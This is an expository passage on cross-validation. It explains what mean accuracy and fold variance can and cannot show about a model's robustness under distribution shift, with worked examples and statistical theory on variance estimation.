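# Cross-validation as evidence of model robustness: what mean accuracy and fold variance can and cannot establish

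## Cross-validation, robustness and distribution shift

Cross-validation estimates how well a predictive model will perform on cases it was not trained on. An analyst splits a single dataset into parts, trains the model on all but one, tests it on the part left out, and repeats this until each part has been used once for testing. This gives an average score and a measure of how much the scores vary between parts. Researchers often present these two numbers as proof that a model is reliable or robust, but those words can refer to quite different claims, which it is important to distinguish.

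Cross-validation is used because a model's score on its own training data is usually too high. Fitting captures chance features of the sample along with real patterns, and the chance features do not recur in new data. Lei (2025), in *A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability*, traces the usual remedy, holding out some data for testing, to a 1931 study by Larson, who pointed out that people ordinarily apply a regression equation to data other than the data used to fit it. But a single held-out set leaves fewer cases for training, and the score depends on which cases happen to be in it.

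*Cross-Validatory Choice and Assessment of Statistical Predictions* (Stone, 1974) gave cross-validation a general form that leaves out each case in turn and builds the predictor from the rest. *Predictivism and Sample Reuse* (Geisser, 1975) described an independently developed scheme that omits one or several observations at a time. Most people now use "k-fold cross-validation" to mean the version that omits whole groups.

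### The procedure, step by step

In k-fold cross-validation, the analyst splits the data into k parts, called folds, where k is commonly five or ten. This example uses k = 10 and 1,000 cases, each with some input features and a correct answer, called the label.

1. Shuffle the cases and deal them at random into ten folds of 100. Where one class is rare, analysts usually stratify, which means dealing out each class separately so that every fold has the same share of it.
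2. Set fold 1 aside and train the model on the other 900 cases. Any step that learns from the data belongs here, including filling in missing values, rescaling features and choosing which features to keep. If the test fold influences any of these, information leaks from the test into the training.
3. Have the trained model predict the labels of the 100 cases in fold 1, and record the share it gets right.
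4. Start again with fold 2 set aside, then fold 3, and so on until there are ten scores.
5. Average the ten scores. This is the cross-validated mean.

The procedure trains ten models, and developers normally deploy none of them. Wilimitis and Walsh (2023) stress in *Practical Considerations and Applied Examples of Cross-Validation for Model Development and Evaluation* that it is a misconception to think cross-validation "returns" a model ready for use. The developer trains an eleventh model on all 1,000 cases and uses the ten scores to estimate how well it will perform.

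Setting k equal to the number of cases gives leave-one-out cross-validation, the form used in Stone's paper. Here it requires training the model 1,000 times, compared with ten times for ten-fold cross-validation.

Analysts also use cross-validation to choose between models, keeping the candidate with the best mean score. That score tends to be too high, because part of the model's lead may be luck on those particular folds. Nested cross-validation addresses this by choosing the model with a second cross-validation inside each training set, so that the outer fold tests the whole procedure, including the choice. Stone already used such an arrangement, which he called a "two-deep" analysis.

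### A worked example

Suppose the ten folds give these accuracies.

| Fold | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 94 | 86 | 92 | 90 | 87 | 93 | 85 | 91 | 93 | 89 |
| Distance from the mean | +4 | −4 | +2 | 0 | −3 | +3 | −5 | +1 | +3 | −1 |
| Distance squared | 16 | 16 | 4 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 25 | 1 | 9 | 1 |

The accuracies of the ten folds add up to 900, so the cross-validated mean is 90%. Their squared distances from the mean add up to 90. Dividing by nine, one less than the number of folds, gives a fold variance of 10, and its square root, the standard deviation, is 3.16 percentage points. A paper would typically report the result as 90.0 ± 3.2%.

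That ± figure describes how far a single fold tends to lie from the mean. It is not a margin of error for the mean itself. For that, the textbook formula divides the fold standard deviation by the square root of the number of folds:

standard error = 3.16 / √10 = 1.0 point

and a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the mean, from 88.0 to 92.0%. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2022), in *Cross-validation*, start from the individual cases instead. They take the standard deviation of the 1,000 separate errors and divide it by √1,000, which for 100 mistakes in 1,000 predictions comes to 0.95 points and an interval from 88.1 to 91.9%. The two routes nearly agree.

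Both intervals are called "naive" because their formulas treat the scores as independent, although any two of the ten training sets share 800 of their 900 cases. The resulting intervals are often too narrow. Intervals are judged by their coverage, the proportion of intervals of that type that contain the true value, which should be 95% for a 95% interval.

### Accuracy, balanced accuracy and AUC

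Accuracy is the share of cases that a model gets right, and it can be high even for a useless model when one class is much larger than the other. Wilimitis and Walsh's tutorial uses intensive care records from a single hospital, in which 10.51% of 41,121 hospital visits ended in death. A rule that predicts survival for every visit would be right about 89.5% of the time but would identify none of the deaths.

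Balanced accuracy removes that advantage. It is the average of the accuracies within each class, so the survival rule gets 100% on the survivors, 0% on the deaths, and 50% overall.

Many models give each case a score, such as an estimated risk, and the cut-off between "yes" and "no" is chosen later. The usual measure for these models is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which is the probability that the model scores a random positive case (here, a patient who died) above a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The mortality models in the tutorial reached cross-validated AUCs between 0.814 and 0.821, depending on the type of cross-validation. Because the AUC depends only on the ranking of cases, a model with a high AUC can still make poor decisions if the cut-off is badly placed.

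### Where the cases come from

Cases are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) when each is a separate draw from the same population. Five visits by one patient are not separate draws, and records gathered over ten years do not come from one population if the patients or instruments changed during that time. Arlot and Celisse (2009), in *A survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection*, identify the i.i.d. assumption as the one that lets held-out cases stand in for new data.

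The source distribution is the population and conditions that produced the training data, including which people it covers, what equipment recorded it, and who assigned the labels and by what rule. The target distribution is the population and conditions in which people will use the model. Distribution shift is any difference between the two. Bates and colleagues assume that future cases come from the same distribution, P, as the training cases, so source and target are identical in their theory, though in practice they may differ.

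### Three things "reliable" can mean

Somebody who calls the 90% model reliable may mean that it will do about as well on new cases from the same source. The direct check is to obtain more such cases and count the mistakes. Wilimitis and Walsh came close to this with their hospital records. They put a random fifth of the visits, 8,224 of them, out of reach, ran cross-validation on the remaining 32,897, retrained the model on all of these with the settings that cross-validation had picked, and tried it on the withheld fifth. For predicting death, cross-validation turned out slightly pessimistic. Even the variants furthest off underestimated the AUC by only about 1 to 2%. That is a good result for cross-validation, and it concerns same-source performance, since the withheld visits came from the same hospital and the same years as the rest. (Even this claim has two readings, one about the particular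 model in hand and one about the average model that the same procedure would produce from other samples of that size.)

A training procedure can also be reliable in the sense that it gives similar results on similar samples. A stable procedure, retrained on another 1,000 cases from the same source, yields a model with much the same predictions. Lei describes stability as the output of a learning algorithm staying relatively unchanged under small perturbations of the training data. In the form of algorithmic stability that matters most for cross-validation, replacing one training case changes the fitted model's losses very little, where a loss is the penalty for the error on a single case. Stability does not imply accuracy. The rule that predicts survival for everybody is perfectly stable, because no training data can alter it.

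A hospital that buys a model from elsewhere usually also wants it to do well when conditions change. Robustness means acceptable performance under stated conditions that differ from those of the training data. No model could be robust to every possible change. A claim of robustness can be tested only if it specifies both the conditions and the required performance, such as "at least 85% accuracy on patients from a second hospital with a different scanner".

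The word "robust" is ambiguous here. Lei notes that stability is closely related to robustness as statisticians have long used the term, so a statistician may call a procedure robust without considering how it would perform at a second hospital.

A classifier can have same-source performance and stability without being robust to a change of setting. Suppose that in a collection of pet photographs, most of the cats lie on sofas and most of the dogs stand on grass. A classifier that relies on the background could get 90% of new photographs from that collection right, and retraining it on another sample from the collection would give much the same classifier. But it would fail on dogs indoors. The background is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the source data but not in the target data.

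In a footnote, Stone preferred the word "assessment" to "validation", which he said had "a ring of excessive confidence about it".

### Three kinds of distribution shift

Stating the conditions under which a model should hold up requires some way of describing how conditions can change. The standard vocabulary comes from Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*. Write X for the inputs and Y for the label. A distribution over cases splits into factors in two ways:

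P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y | X) = P(Y) · P(X | Y)

P(X) is the distribution of inputs, P(Y) is how common each class is, P(Y | X) is the probability of each label for a given input, and P(X | Y) is the distribution of inputs within each class. The kinds of shift differ in which of these distributions change.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes while P(Y | X) stays the same. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a classifier trained to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then used on cartoons. A cartoon cat is still a cat, so the rule for correct labels hasn't changed, but the training data contained no cartoons.

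**The class proportions change.** In prior probability shift, or label shift, P(Y) changes while P(X | Y) stays the same. This is a natural assumption when the label causes the inputs. Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift* uses the example of diseases causing symptoms. Influenza causes the same fever in July as in January, but a much larger share of patients have it in January.

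Such a shift can change a test's accuracy even if the test performs the same within each group. Suppose a test detects 80% of influenza cases and correctly gives a negative result to 95% of people without influenza. If 10% of patients are infected, its accuracy is 0.1 × 80 + 0.9 × 95 = 93.5%. If 40% are infected, its accuracy falls to 0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 95 = 89%. Balanced accuracy is 87.5% in both cases. But the share of patients with a positive result who have influenza rises from 64% to 91%, so P(Y | X) also changes, solely because the proportion infected changed.

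**The relation between input and label changes.** In concept shift, the same input no longer has the same label, or the same probability of having it. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) gives a sudden change in the economy or in loan policy as the common example for lenders. Most applicants with a given income and credit history might repay one year, while many similar applicants default the next. The applications may look the same as before, so comparing old and new inputs would not reveal the change. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) ranks concept shift as the hardest kind of shift for any learning system, because the change happens outside the learning procedure and no method can withstand arbitrary changes in how inputs relate to labels.

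These types are idealised, and a real change of hospital or year can involve several at once. Terminology also varies between fields. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) calls any change in P(X) over time covariate drift, and calls it "pure" covariate drift only when P(Y | X) does not change. According to *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020), researchers who work on data streams commonly call all such changes concept drift.

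### Tests that bring in another source

Random folds mix all the cases together before dividing them. Two other designs keep sources apart:

- Leave-one-source-out is cross-validation in which each fold is a whole hospital, trial, dataset or other source.
- External validation tests a finished model on data collected separately from its training data.

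## Why cross-validation scores are read as evidence of reliability

Researchers who call a model reliable because it did well in cross-validation usually reason as follows, though few write out every step:

1. The model that scored each case had never seen that case.
2. The k scores are close together.
3. So the model does not depend on the particular data used to train it.
4. So it will hold up on new data.

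By design, cross-validation tests each model on cases it was not trained on, as long as no information leaks from the test folds into training. Surveys have found such leakage in many published models. Some textbooks treat this separation of training and test cases as enough to justify conclusions about new data. For example, *Evaluation*, a chapter in a machine-learning textbook, concludes that the cross-validated estimate is a reliable guide to new data because each example is scored only by a model trained without it.

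Cross-validation shows how well a model predicts new data if "new data" means more cases from the same source. The procedure counts a case as new if it was missing from the training set, but a reader may take "new" to mean patients at another hospital or next year's customers, which the procedure has not tested. *Cross-validation is insufficient for model validation* (Keevers, 2019), a report for Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, illustrates the difference with school marks. Leaving out one student at a time shows how well a model predicts the marks of other students at schools in the training data, while leaving out one school at a time shows how well it predicts marks at schools outside that data. A random test set can contain students from both groups of schools, in which case its score averages the two kinds of prediction.

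Similar scores across folds also don't show that the fitted model stays the same when its training data changes. Two yes-or-no classifiers that are each 90% accurate on the same cases can disagree on up to 20% of them, if they make no mistakes in common. *Stability Regularized Cross-Validation* (2025) therefore measures how much the fitted model itself changes when a fold is removed. If this change is large, the model may be unstable even when its score is good. The paper's method for choosing a model's settings penalises both this instability and the cross-validation error.

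Even models that agree case by case may have learned the same mistake. The sofas in the pet photographs appear in every fold, so all ten models can learn to look for them. Keevers cites a real example of a classifier that distinguished newsgroup articles about Christianity from articles about atheism because the word "Posting" was more common in the headers of one group. Random folds preserve such a pattern, which can make the scores both high and similar across folds.

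### The case for trusting the scores

There is some reason to read cross-validation scores as evidence of reliability, because cross-validation is very good at exposing memorisation. A program that only stored its training cases and looked up the answers would score 100% on those cases but do no better than guessing on the held-out ones (unless the data contained duplicates).

Cross-validation also protects against a lucky split, in which the held-out data happen to be easy to predict. *Data-based modeling for hypoglycemia prediction* (Zhang, Yang and Zhou, 2023) reviewed 79 studies on predicting dangerously low blood sugar in people with diabetes. In one of them, Tyler and colleagues tried to predict it during exercise in 20 people. Their model for the whole group was 75% accurate on a single held-out set but 61% accurate in 20-fold cross-validation. For the models fitted to individuals,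 accuracy fell from 84% to 70%. With so few people, it is hard to know which figures are nearer the truth, but anybody who saw only the held-out results would have had no reason to doubt them.

*The Structure of Cross-Validation Error* (2025) reports that earlier work had proved cross-validation better than a single held-out set whenever k is more than two and less than the number of cases, although nobody had established by how much. For some algorithms, cross-validation has no advantage at k = 2 or with leave-one-out. *Optimal Hold-Out Size in Cross-Validation* (2025) reports that averaging over folds typically gives a much less variable estimate than one held-out set.

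The argument for cross-validation is stronger when datasets are small. Six of the 79 hypoglycaemia studies had ten participants or fewer, and holding out a fifth of ten people leaves only two to test on. Cross-validation tests the model on everyone while training on most of them each time. Using more folds leaves more data for training but makes each test set smaller. *Optimal Hold-Out Size* suggests 10 to 20 folds for precise measurements and two to five for noisy data such as surveys.

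Finally, users sometimes need to know how a model performs on data from the same source. A hospital planning to use one of Wilimitis and Walsh's mortality models on similar patients would learn something useful from the model's cross-validated score. Keevers accepts that cross-validation still works when values are missing completely at random, meaning that every value has the same chance of being missing, whatever it is, because the dataset is just smaller. But if the data for a model of income include only men, the score describes the model's performance only for men.

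### How researchers use the scores

Zhang and colleagues found that some form of k-fold cross-validation was the most common way to validate hypoglycaemia models. Of the 79 studies they reviewed, 22 (27.8%) used it and 12 (15.2%) used external validation. The review lists no validation method for about twenty of the others, so the researchers who cross-validated were among the more careful. Zhang and colleagues warn that internal validation may overestimate performance on future patients.

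In two large studies that reported both internal and external validation, the internal scores were only slightly too high, so they were a fair guide to external performance. One study, with 206,435 patients, had an AUC of 0.83 internally and 0.81 and 0.79 on two external groups. In the other, with 35,147 patients, the AUC fell from 0.90 internally to between 0.86 and 0.88 externally. The review describes the internal scores only as "internal" validation, which may not mean cross-validation.

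Papers that explicitly treat cross-validation scores as evidence of robustness are easy to find. *Navigating the microarray landscape*, a review of methods for selecting features from gene-expression data, teaches readers to judge a model's robustness from the mean and standard deviation of its fold scores. *EBR-YOLO*, a paper on detecting bicycles and similar vehicles in drone images, uses the fold standard deviation as its indicator of robustness during training. In *Data-driven and mechanistic modelling of PLGA nanoparticle formation*, a model of polymer nanoparticles explained 98.4% of the variance on average, with a fold standard deviation of one percentage point. The paper concludes that this low deviation "further confirms the stability and robustness of the model".

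However, that sentence also mentions minimal sensitivity to changes in the training and validation sets, so "robustness" there means something close to stability. *Two-Stage Hierarchical Pruning (THP-CNN) of Convolutional Neural Networks*, on identifying bacteria from images of their colonies, goes further. It treats a small standard deviation across folds as a sign that performance is less sensitive to minor variations in the data distribution, and a narrow confidence interval as grounds for more confidence in "real-world scenarios". But random folds all sample one distribution, so they cannot show how well the model would do on images from another laboratory's camera.

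The mammogram classifier in *A Two-Stage Ensemble Machine Learning Pipeline for Breast Cancer Diagnosis* (Martín-Rodríguez, Freire-Bouza and colleagues, 2026) is harder to judge. According to the abstract, "cross-validation confirmed the robustness of the proposed methodology". The images came from different hospitals and a mix of equipment, and the researchers never split a patient's images between the training and test data. Both facts make the claim more plausible than it would be for a single clinic. However, only folds that held out whole hospitals would have tested the classifier on a new hospital.

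The word "independent" can cause the same confusion as "new". In *MultiV_Nm*, Bai, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a model to find a particular chemical modification of RNA and reported both cross-validation and "independent tests". Of the 14,386 sites they had collected from two types of human cell, they used 3,696 for the test and trained on the rest. The test sites were independent in that the model had not seen them, but they came from the same two cell types and the same laboratory technique as the training sites.

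Other papers make narrower claims. *Integrative machine learning-guided in silico and in vitro approach*, a search for molecules that inhibit a mutant enzyme, uses narrow fold deviations as evidence that its models are not learning noise, and limits the claim of stable performance to "the available chemical space". *Deep learning for nanoscience scanning electron microscope image classification* reports 97.13 ± 0.38% over three folds and infers that the model is not sensitive to how the data are split, which is about what such a number can support. (Oddly, the paper gives exactly the same figures for repeated runs with different random seeds, so it is unclear which of the two the ± describes.)

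*Real-Time Driver Safety Scoring Through Inverse Crash Probability Modeling* (2026) also limits its conclusion to the reliability of "the reported metrics". Over 15 folds, from three rounds of five-fold cross-validation, the model had a mean accuracy of 75.7% and a standard deviation of 0.47 points (0.61% of the mean), which the paper classes as excellent stability. The paper reports a naive 95% interval of 75.45 to 75.95%.

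### A rule tested on eight tasks

Leave-one-out cross-validation has even supported a rule for predicting which models will fail under distribution shift. Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, studied conformal prediction, which gives each case a set of possible labels instead of a single one. The method uses a calibration sample to make the sets just large enough to contain the right label at a chosen rate, here 90%. This rate is guaranteed if calibration and future cases are exchangeable, as i.i.d. cases are.

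Lee trained classifiers for eight supply-chain tasks on records from before February 2020. Lee then used half of the records from February to July 2020 to calibrate the label sets and the other half to validate them, and ran the final test on records from after July. All eight tasks therefore went through the same upheaval, the COVID-19 pandemic, but coverage fell by 0.1 points on one task and by 77.1 points on another.

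Consistent validation results did not rule out a large fall in coverage on later records. Lee trained the model for predicting payment terms, the task with the largest fall, 50 times with different random seeds. Mean coverage was 90.8% on the validation records (95% interval 90.7 to 91.0%) and 13.7% on the later records. Across the eight tasks, the spread of validation coverage over the 50 runs had a rank correlation of only 0.45 with the size of the fall, which could easily be chance in so small a sample. These were repeated runs rather than cross-validation folds, but a reader might easily have found their consistency just as reassuring.

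Lee proposes dependence on a single feature as a warning sign. It is measured as the top feature's share of total importance, using SHAP, a method that divides a model's predictions among its input features. If that share exceeds a threshold, the rule predicts failure, meaning that coverage falls by more than 15 points. To check the threshold, Lee left out each task in turn, found the best threshold for the other seven, and applied it to the one left out.

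| Task left out | Top feature's share (%) | Fall in coverage (points) | Threshold from the other seven (%) | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment terms | 54.2 | 77.1 | 45 | Fails, correct |
| Shipping conditions | 50.7 | 71.6 | 45 | Fails, correct |
| Shipping point | 48.8 | 18.5 | 45 | Fails, correct |
| Sales group | 47.3 | 71.2 | 45 | Fails, correct |
| Sales office | 42.6 | 0.1 | 30 | Fails, wrong |
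| Delivery terms (item) | 28.9 | 11.3 | 45 | Holds, correct |
| Plant | 23.9 | 10.6 | 45 | Holds, correct |
| Delivery terms (sales) | 23.7 | 8.5 | 45 | Holds, correct |

Lee reports seven correct predictions out of eight, or 87.5%, and a threshold that "remains stable across folds" at 43.1 ± 5.0%. But any two of the training sets share six of their seven tasks, and all but one include the sales office task. The sales office held up with a share of 42.6%, and the lowest share among the failures was 47.3%, so a threshold of 45% separates them. Without the sales office, any threshold from about 29 to 47% separates the remaining seven tasks perfectly. The procedure picked 30%, which got the sales office wrong, whereas 45% would have got it right. The threshold is therefore stable mostly because of one task. No fold selected the 40% threshold that Lee recommends.

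Eight predictions also leave the accuracy very uncertain. The lower end of the exact 95% interval is the true accuracy p at which seven or more correct answers would occur only 2.5% of the time:

8p⁷(1 − p) + p⁸ = 0.025, so p = 0.473

The upper end is the accuracy at which seven or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time:

1 − p⁸ = 0.025, so p = 0.997

The interval from 47.3 to 99.7% includes 50%, the average accuracy of guessing by coin toss. It also understates the uncertainty, because the formula assumes eight independent trials.

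Lee also tried the 40% threshold on eight datasets from outside the supply chain, and it again got seven right. This is limited support for leave-one-out, because six of the eight models held up, and a rule that never predicted failure would have got those six right. Four of the datasets were controls with no real shift, and the threshold identified only one of the two models that failed. Lee acknowledges most of this. The paper calls the threshold exploratory, describes its evaluation as "post-hoc validation, not prospective assessment", reports the external recall of 0.50, and bases its main claim on a correlation across 16 tasks instead.

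### Where Keevers thinks cross-validation is enough

Keevers objects that cross-validation checks whether a model is consistent with its data but cannot check the data themselves. If experts disagree about the right labels, a high score shows only that the model reproduces one side's labels. His best-known example is Google Flu Trends, which estimated influenza activity from internet searches. It closely matched official American figures in 2007 but got the timing and intensity of influenza wrong between 2009 and 2012. Keevers says the exact cause is unclear, though he suspects changes in the search engine and in how people used it.

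Keevers's report surveys problems from the literature and contains no new experiment. Some of its criticisms apply to much more than cross-validation, as he says of p-values and confidence intervals. No test on the 2007 data could have included changes that came later. He also recognises that some of the faults can be fixed within cross-validation, for example by leaving out whole schools.

Keevers thinks cross-validation works well for structured problems where everybody agrees on what counts as good performance, such as chess, checkers and go. Agreement on the measure isn't enough, however. In another of his examples, the video game Breakout has a clear score, yet Deep-Q, a program that learned to play it, failed when researchers moved the paddle slightly. Chess and go have fixed rules as well as an agreed measure. Where conditions do change, Keevers regards cross-validation as "an initial,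 not a final, model assessment" and recommends monitoring the model after deployment.

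## Statistical theory: what the mean and the fold variance measure

Conditions are most favourable to cross-validation when every case, past or future, is drawn independently from the same population. This i.i.d. assumption often fails in practice. Even when it holds, the cross-validated mean could be estimating any of several different "true" errors, and the fold variance depends more on the size of the folds than on the model.

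### Three errors that the mean could estimate

In the running example, the analyst ends up with a cross-validated error of 10% and eleven models, ten from the folds and one trained on all 1,000 cases. The 10% could be an estimate of:

- the final model's error, meaning the share of all future cases that the eleventh model would get wrong;
- the average error of the ten fitted models, where each model's error is again its error on all future cases;
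- the average error of the procedure, meaning the average over the models that the same training procedure would produce from many fresh samples.

A hospital about to use the final model wants to know that model's error, while a researcher comparing two learning algorithms cares more about the average error of each algorithm.

A small example shows how these can differ. Suppose a quantity is normally distributed with mean 70 and variance 4, and the model predicts every new value to be the average of its training values. If that average is a, the model's expected squared error is 4 + (a − 70)².

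One analyst draws the values 68, 70 and 72 and runs leave-one-out cross-validation, predicting each value with the average of the other two. The predictions are 71, 70 and 69, so the errors are 3, 0 and 3, and the mean squared error is 18/3 = 6. A second analyst draws 70, 72 and 74 and gets the same errors and the same estimate.

| Squared error | Sample 68, 70, 72 | Sample 70, 72, 74 |
|---|---|---|
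| Cross-validation estimate | 6 | 6 |
| Final model | 4 | 8 |
| Average of the three fitted models | 4.67 | 8.67 |
| Average of the procedure, trained on three values | 5.33 | 5.33 |
| Average of the procedure, trained on two values | 6 | 6 |

The second analyst's final model is twice as bad as the first's because the second sample was too high by chance. The analyst cannot detect this from the cross-validation results.

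### Why the estimate does not follow the final model's error

Bates and colleagues proved a general version of this for ordinary least squares, the standard way of fitting a linear equation. They assume that the outcome is a linear function of the inputs plus normally distributed noise with constant variance, and they use squared error. They show that, given the inputs, the cross-validation estimate is statistically independent of the final model's error (Theorem 1). The estimate is therefore no more likely to be high when a sample has produced an unusually bad model.

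The proof is short:

1. The final model's true error depends on the data only through the fitted coefficients.
2. The cross-validation estimate depends only on the residuals, which are the differences between the observed outcomes and the final model's fitted values. To see why, add some linear function of the inputs to every outcome. Least squares absorbs the addition exactly, in every fold, so each prediction rises by as much as the outcome it is compared with and no held-out error changes. The analyst could therefore subtract the final model's fitted values from all the outcomes and still get the same estimate, and after that subtraction only the residuals are left.
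3. In a linear model with normal noise, the fitted coefficients and the residuals are independent. This is a classical result.

In the small example, the only coefficient is the average, which is 70 in one sample and 72 in the other. The residuals are −2, 0 and 2 in both.

Bates and colleagues conclude that, for estimating the error of a model fitted to one dataset, there is no reason to prefer the cross-validation estimate from that dataset to one from a second dataset with the same inputs but freshly drawn outcomes.

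This does not mean that the estimate is usually far from the final model's error. Both scatter around the average error of the procedure, but they scatter separately. The expected squared distance between them is approximately

bias² + variance of the estimate + variance of the final model's error

and the last term disappears if the target is the average error of the procedure instead. It is in this sense that cross-validation estimates the procedure's average error better than the final model's.

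The importance of the distinction depends on the number of features relative to the number of cases. With 1,000 values in the small example instead of three, the final model's squared error would exceed 4 by only about 0.004 on average, while the estimate would have a standard error of about 0.18, so the difference between the targets would be too small to notice. Bates and colleagues find that the difference is also negligible in large samples whenever the number of features stays fixed as the sample grows. When the number of features grows in proportion to the number of cases, the distinction persists and the correlation between the estimate and the final model's error tends to zero. They illustrate the theorem with 100 cases and 20 features, where the naive intervals contained the procedure's average error more often than the final model's error.

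The theorem also applies to bootstrap estimates, and to a single held-out set if the analyst then retrains on all the data. It doesn't cover every use of cross-validation, because the proof requires least squares and squared error. For example, it leaves open how closely a neural network's accuracy follows its cross-validated accuracy, although Bates and colleagues cite earlier researchers who had also noticed a weak relationship.

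### The bias from training on fewer cases

Cross-validation fits each model on only (k − 1)/k of the data, which is 80% with five folds, 90% with ten and 99.9% with leave-one-out on 1,000 cases. Models usually improve with more data, so the estimated error is usually a little too high. For this reason, O'Connell and Speiser (2026), in *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance*, describe cross-validation as conservative for the deployed model.

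In the small example, the procedure's average squared error is 4(1 + 1/m) when it trains on m values, which gives 5.33 for three values and 6 for two. Leave-one-out trains on two values at a time, so its estimate averages 6 rather than 5.33, an upward bias of about 0.67.

For a simple model with few features, Bates and colleagues put the bias on the order of 1/n, where n is the number of cases, which is negligible compared with the estimate's random error. If the number of features grows with the number of cases, the bias does not vanish in large samples when the number of folds is fixed. Bates and colleagues are most cautious about methods that select a few features out of many, because these can behave quite differently on 900 cases than on 1,000. Using more folds reduces the bias in all these situations. Wilimitis and Walsh found slight pessimism in their hospital records, which is in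 the expected direction.

### How much folds differ by chance

Suppose all ten models in the running example were identical, and each had a true accuracy of exactly 90%. Their scores would still differ, because each fold contains a different 100 cases. The standard deviation of a fold's accuracy would be

√(0.90 × 0.10 / 100) = 0.030, or 3.0 percentage points

Chance in the choice of test cases accounts for nearly all of the example's fold standard deviation of 3.16 points. With folds of 1,000 cases, the same calculation gives 0.95 points for the same model.

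A fold standard deviation computed from only ten scores is a rough estimate. If the scores are independent and roughly normal, it will fall within the following ranges 95% of the time.

| Cases per fold | Standard deviation expected by chance (points) | 95% range for the figure from ten folds (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.2 | 2.3 to 6.2 |
| 100 | 3.0 | 1.6 to 4.4 |
| 1,000 | 0.95 | 0.5 to 1.4 |
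| 10,000 | 0.30 | 0.16 to 0.44 |

If one paper reports 90 ± 1.7% and another reports 90 ± 4.3%, both with ten folds of 100 examples, the difference in spread could easily be luck. A result of 90 ± 0.3% may just reflect a large dataset.

The rule that predicts survival for every patient is perfectly stable, yet its accuracy can still vary across folds. On records in which 10.5% of visits end in death, with random folds of 100 visits, its accuracy would have a fold standard deviation of about 3.1 percentage points. Stratifying the folds by outcome would reduce that to practically zero without changing the model.

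A fold standard deviation well above the level expected by chance needs an explanation. With folds of 1,000 cases, for example, a standard deviation of 3 percentage points might come from a training procedure that occasionally fails or from groups of related cases that landed in the same fold. A small standard deviation is much less informative, because large folds produce one whether or not the model is good.

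### Covariance between folds

The naive standard error of 1.0 point for the mean treats the ten scores as independent. Bengio and Grandvalet (2004), in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, examined what happens when they are not. Imagine repeating the whole exercise on many fresh datasets. Because all cases are alike before the draw, three numbers are enough to describe how the individual errors vary and covary over those repetitions:

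- σ², the variance of the error on a single case;
- ω, the covariance between the errors on two cases in the same fold, which the same model has predicted;
- γ, the covariance between the errors on two cases in different folds. Their models share most of their training data, and each of the two cases has helped to train the model that predicts the other.

A positive covariance means that the two errors tend to be high together or low together.

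Write m for the number of cases in a fold. The variance of one fold's score is

F = σ²/m + (m − 1)ω/m

The covariance between the scores of two different folds is γ. Averaging k scores therefore gives a mean with variance

F/k + (k − 1)γ/k

The naive calculation starts from the fold variance, which only measures how far the scores lie from one another. Anything that raises or lowers all of them together drops out of it, so its expected value is F − γ and not F. Dividing by k gives (F − γ)/k. The true variance exceeds this by

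F/k + (k − 1)γ/k − (F − γ)/k = γ

The naive variance of the mean is therefore too small by exactly γ. If γ is positive, as Bates and colleagues say it typically is, the naive interval is too narrow. The formula that uses the 1,000 individual errors gives a variance that is too small by the average covariance over all pairs of cases. With ten folds of 100, that average is about 10% of ω plus 90% of γ, so the choice between the two formulas makes little difference.

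It would be natural to estimate γ from the results and add it back. Bengio and Grandvalet proved that no formula can do this without bias for every distribution. The products of the errors show where the difficulty lies. Let μ be the expected error. Then a single run of cross-validation supplies three averages:

| Average of | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Each error squared | σ² + μ² |
| Products of two errors in the same fold | ω + μ² |
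| Products of two errors in different folds | γ + μ² |

The variance of the cross-validated mean is a weighted sum of σ², ω and γ, with weights 1/n, (m − 1)/n and (n − m)/n. Because these weights add up to 1, applying them to the three averages gives an expected value equal to that variance plus μ², where μ is the unknown the analyst is trying to estimate. Using the square of the cross-validated mean to estimate μ² doesn't help, because its expected value is also μ² plus the variance of the mean.

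Ten scores near 92% could come from a procedure whose average accuracy is 92%, or from one whose average accuracy is 90%, tested on a sample that happened to raise every score by two points. One run of cross-validation cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

The theorem rules out a universal formula based on one ordinary run, but an analyst can still assume more about the model or change the procedure. Bates and colleagues change the procedure by repeating cross-validation within many subsamples and measuring how far off its estimates are. They call this nested cross-validation, but it serves a different purpose from the nested cross-validation used to choose a model's settings. Their intervals are for the final model's error, which cross-validation follows less closely than the procedure's average error. They chose the final model's error because they had found a way to estimate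 how far off cross-validation is for it, but not for the average error. In their harder simulations, the naive intervals missed two to three times as often as they should have.

### The Nadeau–Bengio correction

A popular remedy comes from Nadeau and Bengio (2003), in *Inference for the Generalization Error*. The naive formula multiplies the fold variance by 1/k. The correction adds the ratio of test cases to training cases:

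variance of the mean = (1/k + test size/training size) × fold variance

In the running example, this gives

(1/10 + 100/900) × 10 = 2.11

and the standard error is √2.11 = 1.45 points, up from 1.0. The 95% interval widens from 88.0–92.0% to 87.2–92.8%.

The extra term follows from Nadeau and Bengio's assumption that the correlation between two scores is about equal to the share of the data used for testing, here a tenth. The covariance γ is then a tenth of F. The fold variance, which estimates F − γ, was 10, so F is 11.1 and γ is 1.11, the amount the correction adds.

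Nadeau and Bengio derived this correction for repeated random splits, in which the analyst draws a new random test set each time. Two random test sets of 100 out of 1,000 cases share ten cases on average, and this alone makes their scores correlated. In k-fold cross-validation the test sets never overlap, so the derivation does not apply, and the corrected interval is better treated as a rough allowance. O'Connell and Speiser show that even for random splits, the correction is accurate to leading order only under a condition on how cases influence training. When that condition fails, the corrected variance can be too large or too small.

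### Each case has two roles

O'Connell and Speiser trace the variance back to individual cases. Every case affects the cross-validated mean through its own result when it is in the test fold, and also through the models that it helps to train. They define one influence for each role:

- The test influence is the loss on the case, averaged over possible training sets.
- The training influence is how much including the case in the training data raises or lowers the fitted model's expected loss, multiplied by the size of the training set.

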